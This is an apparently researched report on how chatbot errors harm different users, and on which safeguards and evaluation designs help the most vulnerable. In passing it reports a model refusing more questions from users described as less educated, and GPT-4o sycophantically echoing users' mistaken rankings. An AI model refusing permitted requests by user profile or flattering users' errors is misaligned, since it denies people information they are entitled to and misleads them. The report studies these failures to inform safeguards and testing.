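People with more money use AI more, which offsets some of these disadvantages. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. It found that 49% used chatbots at least sometimes:

| Group | Use chatbots |
|---|---|
| Lower income | 41% |
| Middle income | 49% |
| Upper income | 66% |
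| Ages 18–29 | 66% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% |

If lower-income users suffered five times as much harm as upper-income users, the average lower-income adult would suffer only about three times as much as the average upper-income adult (5 × 41 ÷ 66). This assumes that users in both groups ask the same number of questions.

Use varies even more with age. In Britain, the science department, DSIT, found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months, but only 8% of those aged 85 or over had. The very old have therefore probably suffered little of the total harm so far, however vulnerable they are.

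However, the richer and better educated don't use AI much more for every purpose. In a May 2026 poll, KFF (2026) found that about three in ten adults used AI for health information at least monthly, with little variation by income or education. The offset may therefore be smallest for health, one of the subjects where a wrong answer can do the most damage.

### Who reports being harmed

Polls suggest that harm from chatbot advice is fairly common, but they contain little information about who is harmed. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) describes a British poll by the price-comparison service Uswitch, in which 23% of AI users blamed wrong chatbot advice for a real problem. The problems included embarrassment (30%), financial loss (25%), health scares (24%) and damaged relationships (21%). In an American poll cited in PBS News' *Take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026),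 19% of respondents reported losing more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) cites another survey, in which 10% of users reported that following ChatGPT's guidance had harmed them.

These figures depend heavily on what the pollster asked and what the respondent counted as harm. The American financial poll came from Pearl.com, which offers professional services and so had a commercial interest in the answer. Uswitch's published results don't break down harm by income or education, but they show that 40% of Generation Z had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion, compared with 18% of all adults. Part of that gap is presumably because young people ask chatbots for advice more often.

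People can't report errors they never noticed, so even a well-designed poll could mislead about which groups suffer most. If two groups suffer equal harm, but one traces 60% of it to the chatbot and the other only 30%, the second will appear half as vulnerable as the first. The people least able to spot errors may therefore report the least harm.

Databases of AI incidents have similar problems. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the number of recorded incidents depends on how often harm occurs, how many people use the systems and how readily people report it. Databases built from news stories also favour dramatic events reported in English, so they would miss a pensioner who quietly overpays tax because of an invented rule.

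Mengesha and colleagues searched one such database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which represented anywhere from about 10,000 to 110,000 cases. That range is too wide to work out what share of the cases affected a particular group. *AI Harmonics* (2025) notes that many databases also record too little about the victims to estimate this.

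### What real conversations reveal

Researchers who can read people's conversations can find errors that the users missed. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on chat histories donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of these users, 754 had asked about health, in a total of 15,555 conversations. A language model rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies and classed 21% to 26% of these conversations as high-risk, depending on the country. In every country, more than half of the users who had asked about health had received at least one high-risk reply.

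High-risk replies include much more than fabrications. Of the 128 high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined closely, 48% contained incorrect or directly harmful advice, and 44% failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the problem. The scores measure risk, so they can't show whether anyone was harmed.

Age and gender hardly predicted which conversations were high-risk, except in Nigeria, where 28% of women's conversations were high-risk, compared with 10% of men's. The subject mattered much more. Between 40% and 48% of conversations about managing a particular condition were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those about general health information.

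When the scoring model also had access to what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, it reclassified about a quarter of the seemingly safe conversations as high-risk. For example, fitness advice that suits a healthy adult may injure someone recovering from surgery. Conversations with users over 35 were 1.46 times as likely to be reclassified as those with users under 26, which the researchers attribute to older users having disclosed more illnesses and medicines. This is some of the only evidence that the same answer can be more dangerous for one person than for another, even if both are equally likely to believe it.

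High-risk replies also seem to have been concentrated among some users. Users who asked about health had an average of about 21 health conversations. If everyone had had 21, each with the same 22% chance of a high-risk reply, over 99% of users would have received at least one. The actual share was 52% to 62%. This difference may be only because some people asked far more often than others.

### Many people at modest risk

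The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in 1985 that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. The risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and at least 13 per 1,000 for those aged 40 or over. But the younger group had 78% of all births, so they had about half of the babies with Down's syndrome, compared with 13% for the older group.

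The same is true in the illustration of serious losses. The least able tenth of users face a risk of 11%, five times the 2.2% average for everyone else, but the other nine tenths still suffer 64% of the losses.

Rose wrote that doctors can find and treat people at high risk, or try to lower the risk for the whole population. In the first illustration, halving acceptance among the least able tenth would prevent about 7% of accepted errors, while cutting everyone's acceptance by a tenth would prevent 10%. In the second, halving the risk for the least able tenth would prevent 18% of serious losses, compared with 10% from cutting everyone's risk by a tenth. Rose thought that many diseases would need both approaches. He also acknowledged that population-wide measures offer each person so little that few feel motivated to take part.

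He also argued that if everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing people with and without lung cancer would conclude that it was a genetic disease, because smoking could not explain why only some people got it. Similarly, nearly every user of an AI assistant reads fluent, assured prose, so a study that compares users with one another can show who is more susceptible to it, but not how much it leads users as a whole to accept answers.

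### What a questionnaire would miss

Even if harm were concentrated, a short questionnaire would do a poor job of finding the people concerned. Suppose its score correlates at 0.3 with how many wrong answers people accept, slightly stronger than the link between bullshit receptivity and belief in false headlines. A company gives it to 1,000 users and flags the 200 with the riskiest scores, hoping to find the 200 who really accept the most wrong answers. If both measures follow bell curves, the result is roughly this:

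| | Among the 200 who accept most | Among the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 66 | 134 |
| Not flagged | 134 | 666 |

The questionnaire misses two thirds of the people it is meant to identify, and two thirds of those it flags are not in that group. This is slightly better than random selection, since 200 users picked at random would have included 40 of the people in the group. With a correlation of 0.5, higher than any single trait has reached in this research, the questionnaire would find 87 of them and miss 113.

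Even a perfect test of ability would not reliably predict who will suffer a rare loss. In the second illustration, 89% of the least able tenth get through the year without a serious loss. A company that restricted this group's use of the assistant would deny all of them its correct answers to protect about one in nine.

### Overlapping disadvantages

The argument that harm is concentrated rests on disadvantages that tend to occur together. A person with little schooling may know less about the subject, be less practised at questioning an answer, know nobody who could correct it, and have less money to recover from a mistake. If these disadvantages do occur together, the worst-off group will fare much worse than any single one would suggest.

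In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught 318 university students either game theory or the programming language Python, and gave two thirds of them access to an OpenAI model. Some of those with access engaged critically with the AI by trying the problems first, checking its answers or correcting its mistakes, while others copied its answers or ignored it. In both courses, students who started with more relevant knowledge were more likely to engage critically. In the game theory course, students from higher-ranked universities were also more likely to do so.

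The students who engaged critically also did better in an exam they took without AI. However, Yi and colleagues measured how much the students learned, not how many wrong answers they accepted, and even a low-ranked university excludes most people with little education. The study supports the idea that disadvantages overlap, but it doesn't show how much harm results.

The case that harm is concentrated in identifiable groups is stronger for severe outcomes, because groups can differ more in how much harm they suffer. A made-up drug dose is most dangerous to someone who is already ill, believes the answer and can't reach a pharmacist. That person may be easier to identify by their circumstances than by their personality.

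However, ordinary participants accepted most of the wrong answers in several experiments, doctors and lawyers also rely on fabrications, and better-off people use assistants more. This makes it very unlikely that a gullible minority accounts for most accepted errors, but it is weaker evidence against severe losses being concentrated in identifiable groups. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing, for example, may be fined but usually has savings, insurance or colleagues to fall back on.

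The two cases are compatible because they mostly concern different outcomes. I'd guess that the number of errors people accept depends more on how much they use AI assistants than on any personal trait, but that ruined finances and missed diagnoses are noticeably more common among people who are poor, ill or without other advice.

### People missing from the samples

Most experiments on wrong AI answers use students or people paid to complete online surveys and tasks. Few of these participants are likely to struggle with written information, so the results could greatly understate how concentrated severe harm is.

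Suppose a panel includes nobody from the least able tenth of users. In the illustration of serious losses, researchers would estimate the average risk at 2.2% instead of 3.1%. They would find that the least able tenth of their panel bore about 25% of the losses, compared with a true figure of 36% for the least able tenth of the population. The panel group's share of accepted errors would still be about 13%. Online panels may therefore show fairly accurately how widely errors spread, but understate both the risk of serious losses and how heavily those losses fall on the least able users.

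Web surveys also miss people who never go online, but this may not distort the results much because those people don't use chatbots either. Missing people who use a free assistant on their phone but never take part in research is a greater concern. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had this problem too, since they recruited through a crowdsourcing platform and their participants in India and Pakistan were disproportionately young and male.

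Pollsters have ways to reach more of these people. KFF added randomly dialled prepaid mobile numbers to both of its samples, and Gallup posted printed questionnaires to people without regular internet access. Those surveys asked about use and trust, but no one seems to have recruited people this way and counted how many wrong answers they accepted.

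## Which safeguards help the users most at risk?

The most promising safeguard is an assistant that makes up fewer answers, because users who accept the largest share of errors benefit most from seeing fewer of them. Warnings, prompts to reflect and training all require users to spot errors themselves. Each has made people rely less on AI in at least one experiment, but researchers have seldom checked whether people also rejected more correct answers, or whether the most vulnerable users benefited.

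A good safeguard lowers acceptance of wrong answers without lowering acceptance of right ones. In experiments, clickable sources have done this, and so has pay combined with feedback. A safeguard that only makes people warier leads them to reject more right answers too.

### Warnings

Many chat pages carry a line such as "AI can make mistakes". An early experiment suggested that a line like this helps a little. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 Americans answers written by GPT-3.5, a third of them true, a third slightly false and a third badly false. One question was what colour the sun looks from space, and the three answers were white, pale violet and neon green. About half the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. Everyone rated accuracy from 1 to 5:

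| Answers | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Slightly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Badly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in the false answers but not in the true ones, as a safeguard should. The effect was small, though, and people who saw the warning still rated the slightly false answers above the middle of the scale. They also knew they were judging accuracy, whereas someone who has seen the same warning under every chat for a year may no longer notice it.

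Fuller warnings have a larger effect, at least on trust. In the experiment in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, from November 2026, 116 of the 500 American participants saw only the usual short disclaimer. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a health conversation that had gone wrong. Average trust in AI for health information was 2.73 out of 5 among those who read the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the disclaimer, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than general ones did. Explaining how language models work made no clear difference.

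The cards had the most effect on people who knew little about AI, as measured by two test questions. Among participants who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew the least trusted AI the most. The cards lowered trust by about 0.7 points among people who got both questions wrong and about 0.1 points among those who got both right, based on a rough calculation from the published coefficients.

Only people with high AI literacy became more confident about when to rely on AI, and people with a low need for cognition became less confident. Some of that lost confidence may be a healthy correction, because among participants who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least were the most confident in their judgement. Still, people are poorly protected if they learn to worry without learning what to check. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but few wrote how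 they would do it. The comparisons by literacy and need for cognition were exploratory, so they need to be confirmed in another experiment.

The experiment measured trust, not whether people accepted wrong answers, and lower trust has a drawback. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong but more accurate when it was right. Blanchard and colleagues describe another experiment, with 400 participants, that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the AI. In some conditions, people became more confident after choosing badly.

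### Making people think first

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, make users stop and think before they can accept an answer. Psychologists borrowed the idea from medicine, where a checklist or a required pause can interrupt a hasty diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 American online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly for three quarters of the meals. In the ordinary version, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. Only the last design required a decision before the AI's answer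 appeared, but the three did not differ significantly in their effects.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary version and 48% of the time with forced reflection. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time in the ordinary version and 27% with forced reflection, still much worse than the 49% that people managed on the same meals without AI.

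Forced reflection didn't improve accuracy over all meals (57% against 56%), so people must have lost some right answers. Based on the published averages, they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72% in the ordinary version. People therefore became somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones (sensitivity, d′, rose from about 0.2 to 0.5) and somewhat warier of both (the threshold, c, rose from about −0.5 to −0.2).

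Whether forced reflection is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. It led to about 19 more right answers per 100 questions where the AI was wrong, and about five fewer per 100 where the AI was right. If these figures held elsewhere, forced reflection would raise accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an assistant that was wrong 5% of the time, users would gain about one right answer in every 100 questions and lose nearly five.

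Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forced reflection mainly benefited people with a high need for cognition, who are probably not the ones most in need of help. The table shows how often people followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient:

| Need for cognition | Ordinary version | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 57% |
| Low | 50% | 37% |

Overreliance fell by about a quarter in both groups, though the fall was statistically significant only in the high group. The published standard errors imply that the difference between the two falls, 20 points against 13, could easily be due to chance. The best evidence for unequal benefit comes from the full task of finding both the ingredient and its best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the success rate on that task rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, but the difference between those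 gains could also be due to chance.

People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, also followed the wrong suggestions more often in both versions, contrary to what the puzzle experiments would suggest. This was partly because people with a low need for cognition more often made a different mistake of their own. With forced reflection, the high group liked and trusted the AI less, while the low group's ratings hardly changed, so people who dislike effortful thinking might tolerate stricter designs than expected.

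Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) later compared different prompts for reflection. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the tasks. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, some had to imagine what would happen if an important step failed or changed, some did both, and some got no prompt. People who looked for assumptions let through the fewest errors, significantly fewer than those who imagined failures or changes, but not significantly fewer than those who got no prompt.

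The paper's adjusted analysis appears to contradict even this modest result. In it, people who looked for assumptions had lower odds of judging the AI's work correctly than people with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45). But the analysis ranks all four groups in the reverse order of their raw accuracy, and it also reverses the ranking of tasks with and without errors. Ghosh and colleagues may therefore have modelled the odds of an incorrect judgement by mistake. If so, looking for assumptions roughly doubled the odds of a correct judgement, and actively open-minded people judged the AI's work better than others, not worse, which matches the headline studies.

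### An assistant that declines

Abstention, in which an assistant declines to answer when it is unsure, prevents errors that users would otherwise have to detect. Its protection therefore doesn't depend on the user's numeracy, mood or available time.

Suppose an assistant gets ten of every 100 questions wrong, and its developer then trains it to decline when its confidence is low. It declines five questions it would have got wrong and, because its confidence estimates are imperfect, five it would have got right. Anna, who accepts 60% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, avoids three errors and loses 4.5 good answers. Ben, who accepts 22% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones, avoids about one error and loses three good answers. Anna therefore loses 1.5 good answers for each error avoided, while Ben loses 2.7. The more credulous user gets the better trade-off, and the developer doesn't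 have to identify which users are credulous.

Abstention also helps people who see more errors because of their subject or language, as long as the model's confidence is lower where it is more likely to be wrong. These people will get "I don't know" more often, so they need another source of answers. Abstention can't remove errors that the model makes with high confidence.

Developers might worry that people will lose faith in an assistant that sometimes declines. The October 2026 experiment in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* suggests that the effect depends on how expert people think they are. Its 455 participants made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card, first alone and then with advice from an AI. For about half of them, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle four decisions, having told them beforehand that it would advise only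 when its input would help. The researchers then compared how often people switched to its recommendation on the last two decisions:

| Self-rated financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The rise among self-rated experts mostly reflects a drop among the experts they were compared with. When their first answer was poor, experts whose AI always gave advice became less willing to take it as the session went on, while experts whose AI sometimes declined to advise did not. The experts whose AI sometimes declined also reported less mental effort. The fall among everyone else was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

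All the advice in this experiment was sound, so the results measure only willingness to accept good advice. They can't show whether abstention makes people more or less likely to accept the remaining errors. The AI also declined at random, whereas a model that declined mostly when it would have been wrong would deserve more trust in its other answers. For the less expert majority, a possible drop of about five points in acceptance seems worthwhile if abstention removes a good share of the model's errors.

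Self-rated expertise made a difference, but accuracy on the first answers did not. An assistant that adapted to how expert a user seemed could therefore be responding to the user's self-confidence.

### Training users

Two recent attempts to teach people about AI had encouraging results, but both measured resistance to persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a language model set up to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences warning that such models make mistakes and that people can also instruct them to persuade or manipulate. Without the warning, participants' views moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. The warning cut that movement by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%) and did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI overall.

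Orchinik and Rand caution that the warning may work differently for factual beliefs. It will probably help less there, because it tells people to look for a motive and a fabricated answer has no motive behind it.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a game in which people act as a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and learning which replies earn a reward. The 274 participants played the game or watched a video on the history of AI. An AI agent then asked them to donate to a children's charity, tried to get money from them for no stated cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. Playing the game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, although the interval is wide, from 4% to 65%.

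The share of people persuaded fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so the game may have made people warier in general. But among those who paid, players gave more to the charity than non-players did, and less to the agent with no cause. The game also raised participants' ratings of their own AI literacy, but self-ratings are weak evidence of tested knowledge.

A school experiment comes closer to measuring sensitivity. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 76 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, and 40 others did not. Two days later, both groups used a chatbot for six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Trained pupils accepted the incomplete prompts less often than untrained pupils (52% against 67%) but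 accepted the complete ones almost as often (74% against 79%). After using an incomplete prompt, trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for untrained pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's response was correct.

This pattern is encouraging, but the school assigned whole classes to the workshop, so the groups may already have differed. The poor prompts mostly produced vague or incomplete responses rather than invented facts, and the workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources. Nobody tested whether the benefit lasted beyond two days.

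Training may also do too little for people who start with wrong ideas, because an assistant can pick up those ideas from the conversation. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied 60 adults with little experience of chatbots, whose average age was 50. The participants ranked items for surviving an emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then ranked the items again. People whose first rankings were worse got worse advice. For every four more wrong items in a person's own list, the assistant's list had about one more on average.

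Everyone then watched a video about AI's limits and its tendency to agree with users. Half also learned how to counter that tendency, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of the question and asking for criticism. The other half learned general tips for writing prompts. The assistant became less likely to repeat the first group's ranking errors, but it still repeated them about as often as the other group's, and the first group's final rankings were no better. With 60 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that the systems need to change as well as the users.

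### Protecting everyone or only some

The case for tailoring safeguards is that people need different help. A card about AI's risks may correct someone who trusts AI blindly, but an engineer may already know what it says. A patient who struggles with percentages is better served by "one person in 500" than by a relative risk reduction, and a frightened parent may need a phone number more than a list of possible diagnoses. Giving everyone the strictest safeguards would waste most users' time and teach them to click past the safeguards.

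An assistant first has to work out which users need safeguards. Even a questionnaire could miss two thirds of the people it was meant to find, and guessing from spelling or vocabulary could be worse. A professor writing in a second language might get a simplified answer that leaves out detail she needs, while a fluent, confident user who accepts every answer would get no protection.

Guessing which users are vulnerable also means collecting or inferring facts about their schooling, health and state of mind that they may not want a company to hold. Users who discover that an assistant has classed them as gullible will reasonably feel insulted. Some may also be denied information, as when Claude 3 Opus refused more questions from users whose biographies described little education.

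Companies can avoid most of these drawbacks by adapting safeguards to the question instead of the person. An assistant could require a source for every dose, decline more readily when the subject is medication, and ask what other medicines the user takes before it answers. These safeguards would apply to a pharmacist as well as to someone who left school at 14. The figures from the meal experiment also support this approach, since forced reflection is worth its drawbacks only where errors are common or serious.

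Users can also choose help for themselves. If everyone has a button for a plainer explanation, the assistant doesn't have to guess who needs one, though the button would also make invented figures easier to absorb. When people mention that they are pregnant or recovering from surgery, an assistant should take this into account because it changes which answer is safe. Using health information that people volunteer is different from estimating how easily they can be fooled.

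Universal safeguards won't be enough for everyone. Someone who is seriously ill and has no doctor stands to lose more from the same error than other users do. A hospital or charity that already knows its patients can offer them a person to call, without having to infer their circumstances from a chat or restrict what the assistant tells them.

### What the law requires

The law protects some vulnerable users from exploitation but does little about unintentional errors. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It covers a system's effect as well as its objective, so the company need not intend the distortion. But an assistant that gives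 everyone the same invented drug dose would be hard to describe as exploiting anyone's age or poverty. The article also doesn't list low numeracy, weak cognitive reflection or a readiness to believe as vulnerabilities.

An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, comes closer. It protects consumers who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a trader could reasonably foresee that a practice would distort the behaviour only of such a group, courts must judge it from the viewpoint of an average member of that group. This could apply when a shop's chatbot invents a discount or a refund rule. But the group has to be clearly identifiable, and the research on receptivity and reflection is of little help in identifying credulous people. A false statement that would mislead the average consumer can break the directive's general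 rules even without proof that the customer was vulnerable.

EU data protection law also limits targeted safeguards. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs explicit consent or another listed exception to process data that reveals someone's health. This rule could cover an assistant that infers a user's illness, even if the purpose is to apply stricter safeguards.

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The reminder addresses emotional attachment, but a teenager who reads it could still believe a made-up answer about medication.

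## How should an evaluation choose the people it tests on?

The only way to tell whether a safeguard helps the users most at risk is to test it on some of them. Evaluators should decide in advance which groups matter, recruit extra people from the small ones, and count how many wrong answers each group accepts. Simulating users with language models is cheaper, but the models are poor at predicting how people differ from one another, which the evaluation needs to measure.

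### What benchmarks and system cards measure

A factual benchmark such as AA-Omniscience measures how often a model is wrong, not how often users believe its wrong answers. Suppose one assistant gets 10% of questions wrong, but its errors look odd and users accept only a fifth of them. Another gets 5% wrong, but its errors are plausible and users accept three fifths. The second assistant scores better on the benchmark, but its users accept three wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with two for the first.

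The hallucination test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Using real questions is an advantage over using exam questions, but the test includes a conversation only if somebody noticed a mistake.

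OpenAI tests its model on mental health and self-harm by having simulated users hold long conversations with it and scoring its replies. Anthropic also tests how Claude Mythos 5.1 handles requests that touch on users' wellbeing. Such tests can catch bad replies but can't show how a real person would have interpreted them.

Google has measured effects on people for a different risk, harmful manipulation, which its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists among its four main areas of severe risk. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests. In nine experiments, 10,101 crowd-workers in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Two thirds of them discussed it with a model instructed to sway them. The rest read one-sided information cards, so the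 comparison shows the model's effect beyond that of ordinary slanted text.

Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a statistically significant difference, so results from one country may not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues also point out that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

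*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI helps people misuse chemistry or biology, stresses that participants should represent the users who matter most. Experts interviewed for it suggested recording participants' education, subject background, experience with AI and cognitive traits. The same list would suit a study of fabricated answers.

### A test of the model and its users

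To measure both error and belief, an evaluator could give people questions to answer with an assistant's help and prepare a correct and a fabricated version of each of the assistant's answers. Randomly choosing which version each person sees would keep the fabrications from all falling on the hardest questions. Perhaps one answer in ten or twenty should be wrong, as in ordinary use, because people who see errors in half the answers may become more suspicious than they would be at home.

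Participants should use the answers, for example to fill in a form or choose a product, instead of rating whether they are true. Blanchard and colleagues note that in ordinary cooperative conversation, people seldom assess whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to, and a rating question is such a prompt. The evaluator should also record who opens a source or changes an answer. Satisfaction is not a substitute for these measures, because in one experiment in Blanchard and colleagues' review, people choosing a car were happier with an AI search tool even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

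A control group answers the same questions without AI, using whatever else they normally would. If 40% of people with the assistant believe a fabricated figure, and 12% of the control group believe it too, the assistant accounts for 28 percentage points of the false belief. The control group also shows how much people gain from the assistant's correct answers, a benefit that a safeguard could take away.

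The evaluator should then report sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) for each group. Suppose people with low literacy accept 40% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones, while everyone else accepts 30% and 72%. Both groups have a d′ of about 1.1, but the first is more willing to accept any answer (a c of −0.29 against −0.03), so a warning might help them. If everyone else had also accepted 80% of right answers, the gap in accepting wrong ones would reflect the first group's lower sensitivity, and clearer sources would help more than a warning.

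### How many people each group needs

Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting that one group accepts 40% of wrong answers and another 30%, using the usual 5% significance level. If each person sees one wrong answer, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

A slightly more exact formula gives about 355, far more than most researchers recruit. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a finding that user studies at leading venues such as CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, have a median of 20 participants. A study with two groups of ten could reliably detect only a gap of about 60 points or more.

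If the group of interest makes up 10% of the population, a simple random sample needs about 3,550 people to include 355 of them. About 2,070 would be enough just to detect the difference, because the other 90% provide such a precise figure to compare with. Recruiting the two groups equally takes only 710:

| Design | People | In the group of interest | Margin of error, that group | Margin of error, whole population |
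|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 3,550 | 355 | ±5.1 points | ±1.5 points |
| Smaller random sample | 2,070 | 207 | ±6.7 points | ±2.0 points |
| Equal groups | 710 | 355 | ±5.1 points | ±4.3 points |

Equal recruitment gives a less precise estimate for the whole population. Half of the sample comes from a tenth of the population, so the evaluator has to give each of those people a weight of 0.2 and everyone else a weight of 1.8. The variance of the overall estimate grows by a factor equal to the average of the squared weights, (0.2² + 1.8²) ÷ 2 = 1.64. The 710 people therefore estimate the population average about as precisely as 430 people chosen at random. Equal recruitment is still a good choice if the evaluation is mainly about the small group.

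Asking each person more questions also helps, but less than one might hope, because someone who accepts one wrong answer is likely to accept the next. If a person's responses to any two wrong answers correlate at ρ, then m wrong answers per person carry as much information as m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ] answers from different people. The differences between people in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues imply a ρ of roughly 0.25. With one answer in ten wrong, the requirements are:

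| Questions per person | Wrong answers per person | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 355 |
| 20 | 2 | about 220 |
| 50 | 5 | about 140 |
| 100 | 10 | about 115 |

An evaluator who treated the ten wrong answers in the last row as independent would recruit 36 people per group instead of 115. Even with unlimited questions, each group would need at least about 90 people. Twenty questions per person seems a sensible compromise, since few people will answer 100 as carefully as they would a question of their own. The fabrications should also vary between participants, or the result may depend on a few that happen to be convincing.

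Showing that a safeguard helps one group more than another requires far more people than showing that it helps one group. Suppose a prompt lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 30% among vulnerable people and from 30% to 25% among everyone else. If each participant sees one wrong answer, 710 vulnerable people are enough to show that the prompt helps them. Showing that it helps them more than others requires about 2,660 people in each of four groups (vulnerable people and others, with and without the prompt), or more than 10,600 in all. With 199 participants, Buçinca and colleagues had little chance of settling whether forced reflection mainly benefits people who enjoy thinking.

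### Which groups to recruit

An evaluator can't recruit separately for every trait that might matter. Splitting people into two groups on each of six traits (literacy, numeracy, language, subject knowledge, age and reliance on AI as their only source) gives 64 combinations, and recruiting 355 people for each would take 22,720 people. Recruiting on two or three of these traits and measuring the rest is more practical.

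An evaluation should give priority to literacy and numeracy, measured by tests rather than self-ratings, because most samples include few people with low scores. It should also consider language, which affects both how often the assistant is wrong and how easily the user can judge the answer. Any evaluation concerned with severe harm should include people who have nobody else to ask, because an error can harm them more.

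People know more about some subjects than others, so a short quiz on each subject is more useful than a label such as "expert". Simple quotas are enough for age, provided that the oldest band extends past 55. Trust in AI is worth measuring before the task, because catching the assistant in a mistake can lower that trust.

Finding people with low literacy means testing many who turn out not to have it. If a tenth of the population has low literacy, an evaluator must screen about 3,550 people to find 355. With a three-minute test, screening takes about 180 hours of participants' time, and 710 half-hour sessions take another 355 hours. The total of about 530 hours is still roughly half of the 1,035 hours that the smaller random sample would need.

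### Where to find them

Online panels are quick and cheap, and they can match a country's population on traits such as age and sex. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) used a sample of 1,000 people from the recruitment platform Prolific and describes the sample as representative of the UK. But everyone on a panel chose to earn money by reading instructions on a screen. Balancing their ages doesn't add people who avoid written tasks, and weighting can't make up for the absence of a whole group.

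Students are even more convenient to test. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most laboratory studies of how much AI helps people will use college students, who are likely to be motivated and already familiar with AI. Student samples can show that an effect exists, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but not how large it is among people who left school at 16.

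In a probability sample, researchers draw names or addresses at random, so everyone has a known chance of selection. This is the best basis for national estimates, but people can still decline to take part. If those with low literacy agree half as often as others, their share falls from 10% to about 5%, and a sample of 3,550 contains about 190 of them instead of 355. Telephone calls, home visits and an offer to read the questions aloud should help recruit them.

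Evaluators can recruit people whom panels miss through clinics, libraries and adult literacy classes. Clinics and libraries are not good places to find people who rely on an assistant because they have no one else, since people there have a doctor or librarian to ask. An evaluator could use a probability sample for the population figures and recruit from these places to fill out the small groups. The evaluator could then report the two separately, because nobody knows what chance a library visitor had of being selected.

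### Can a language model play the user?

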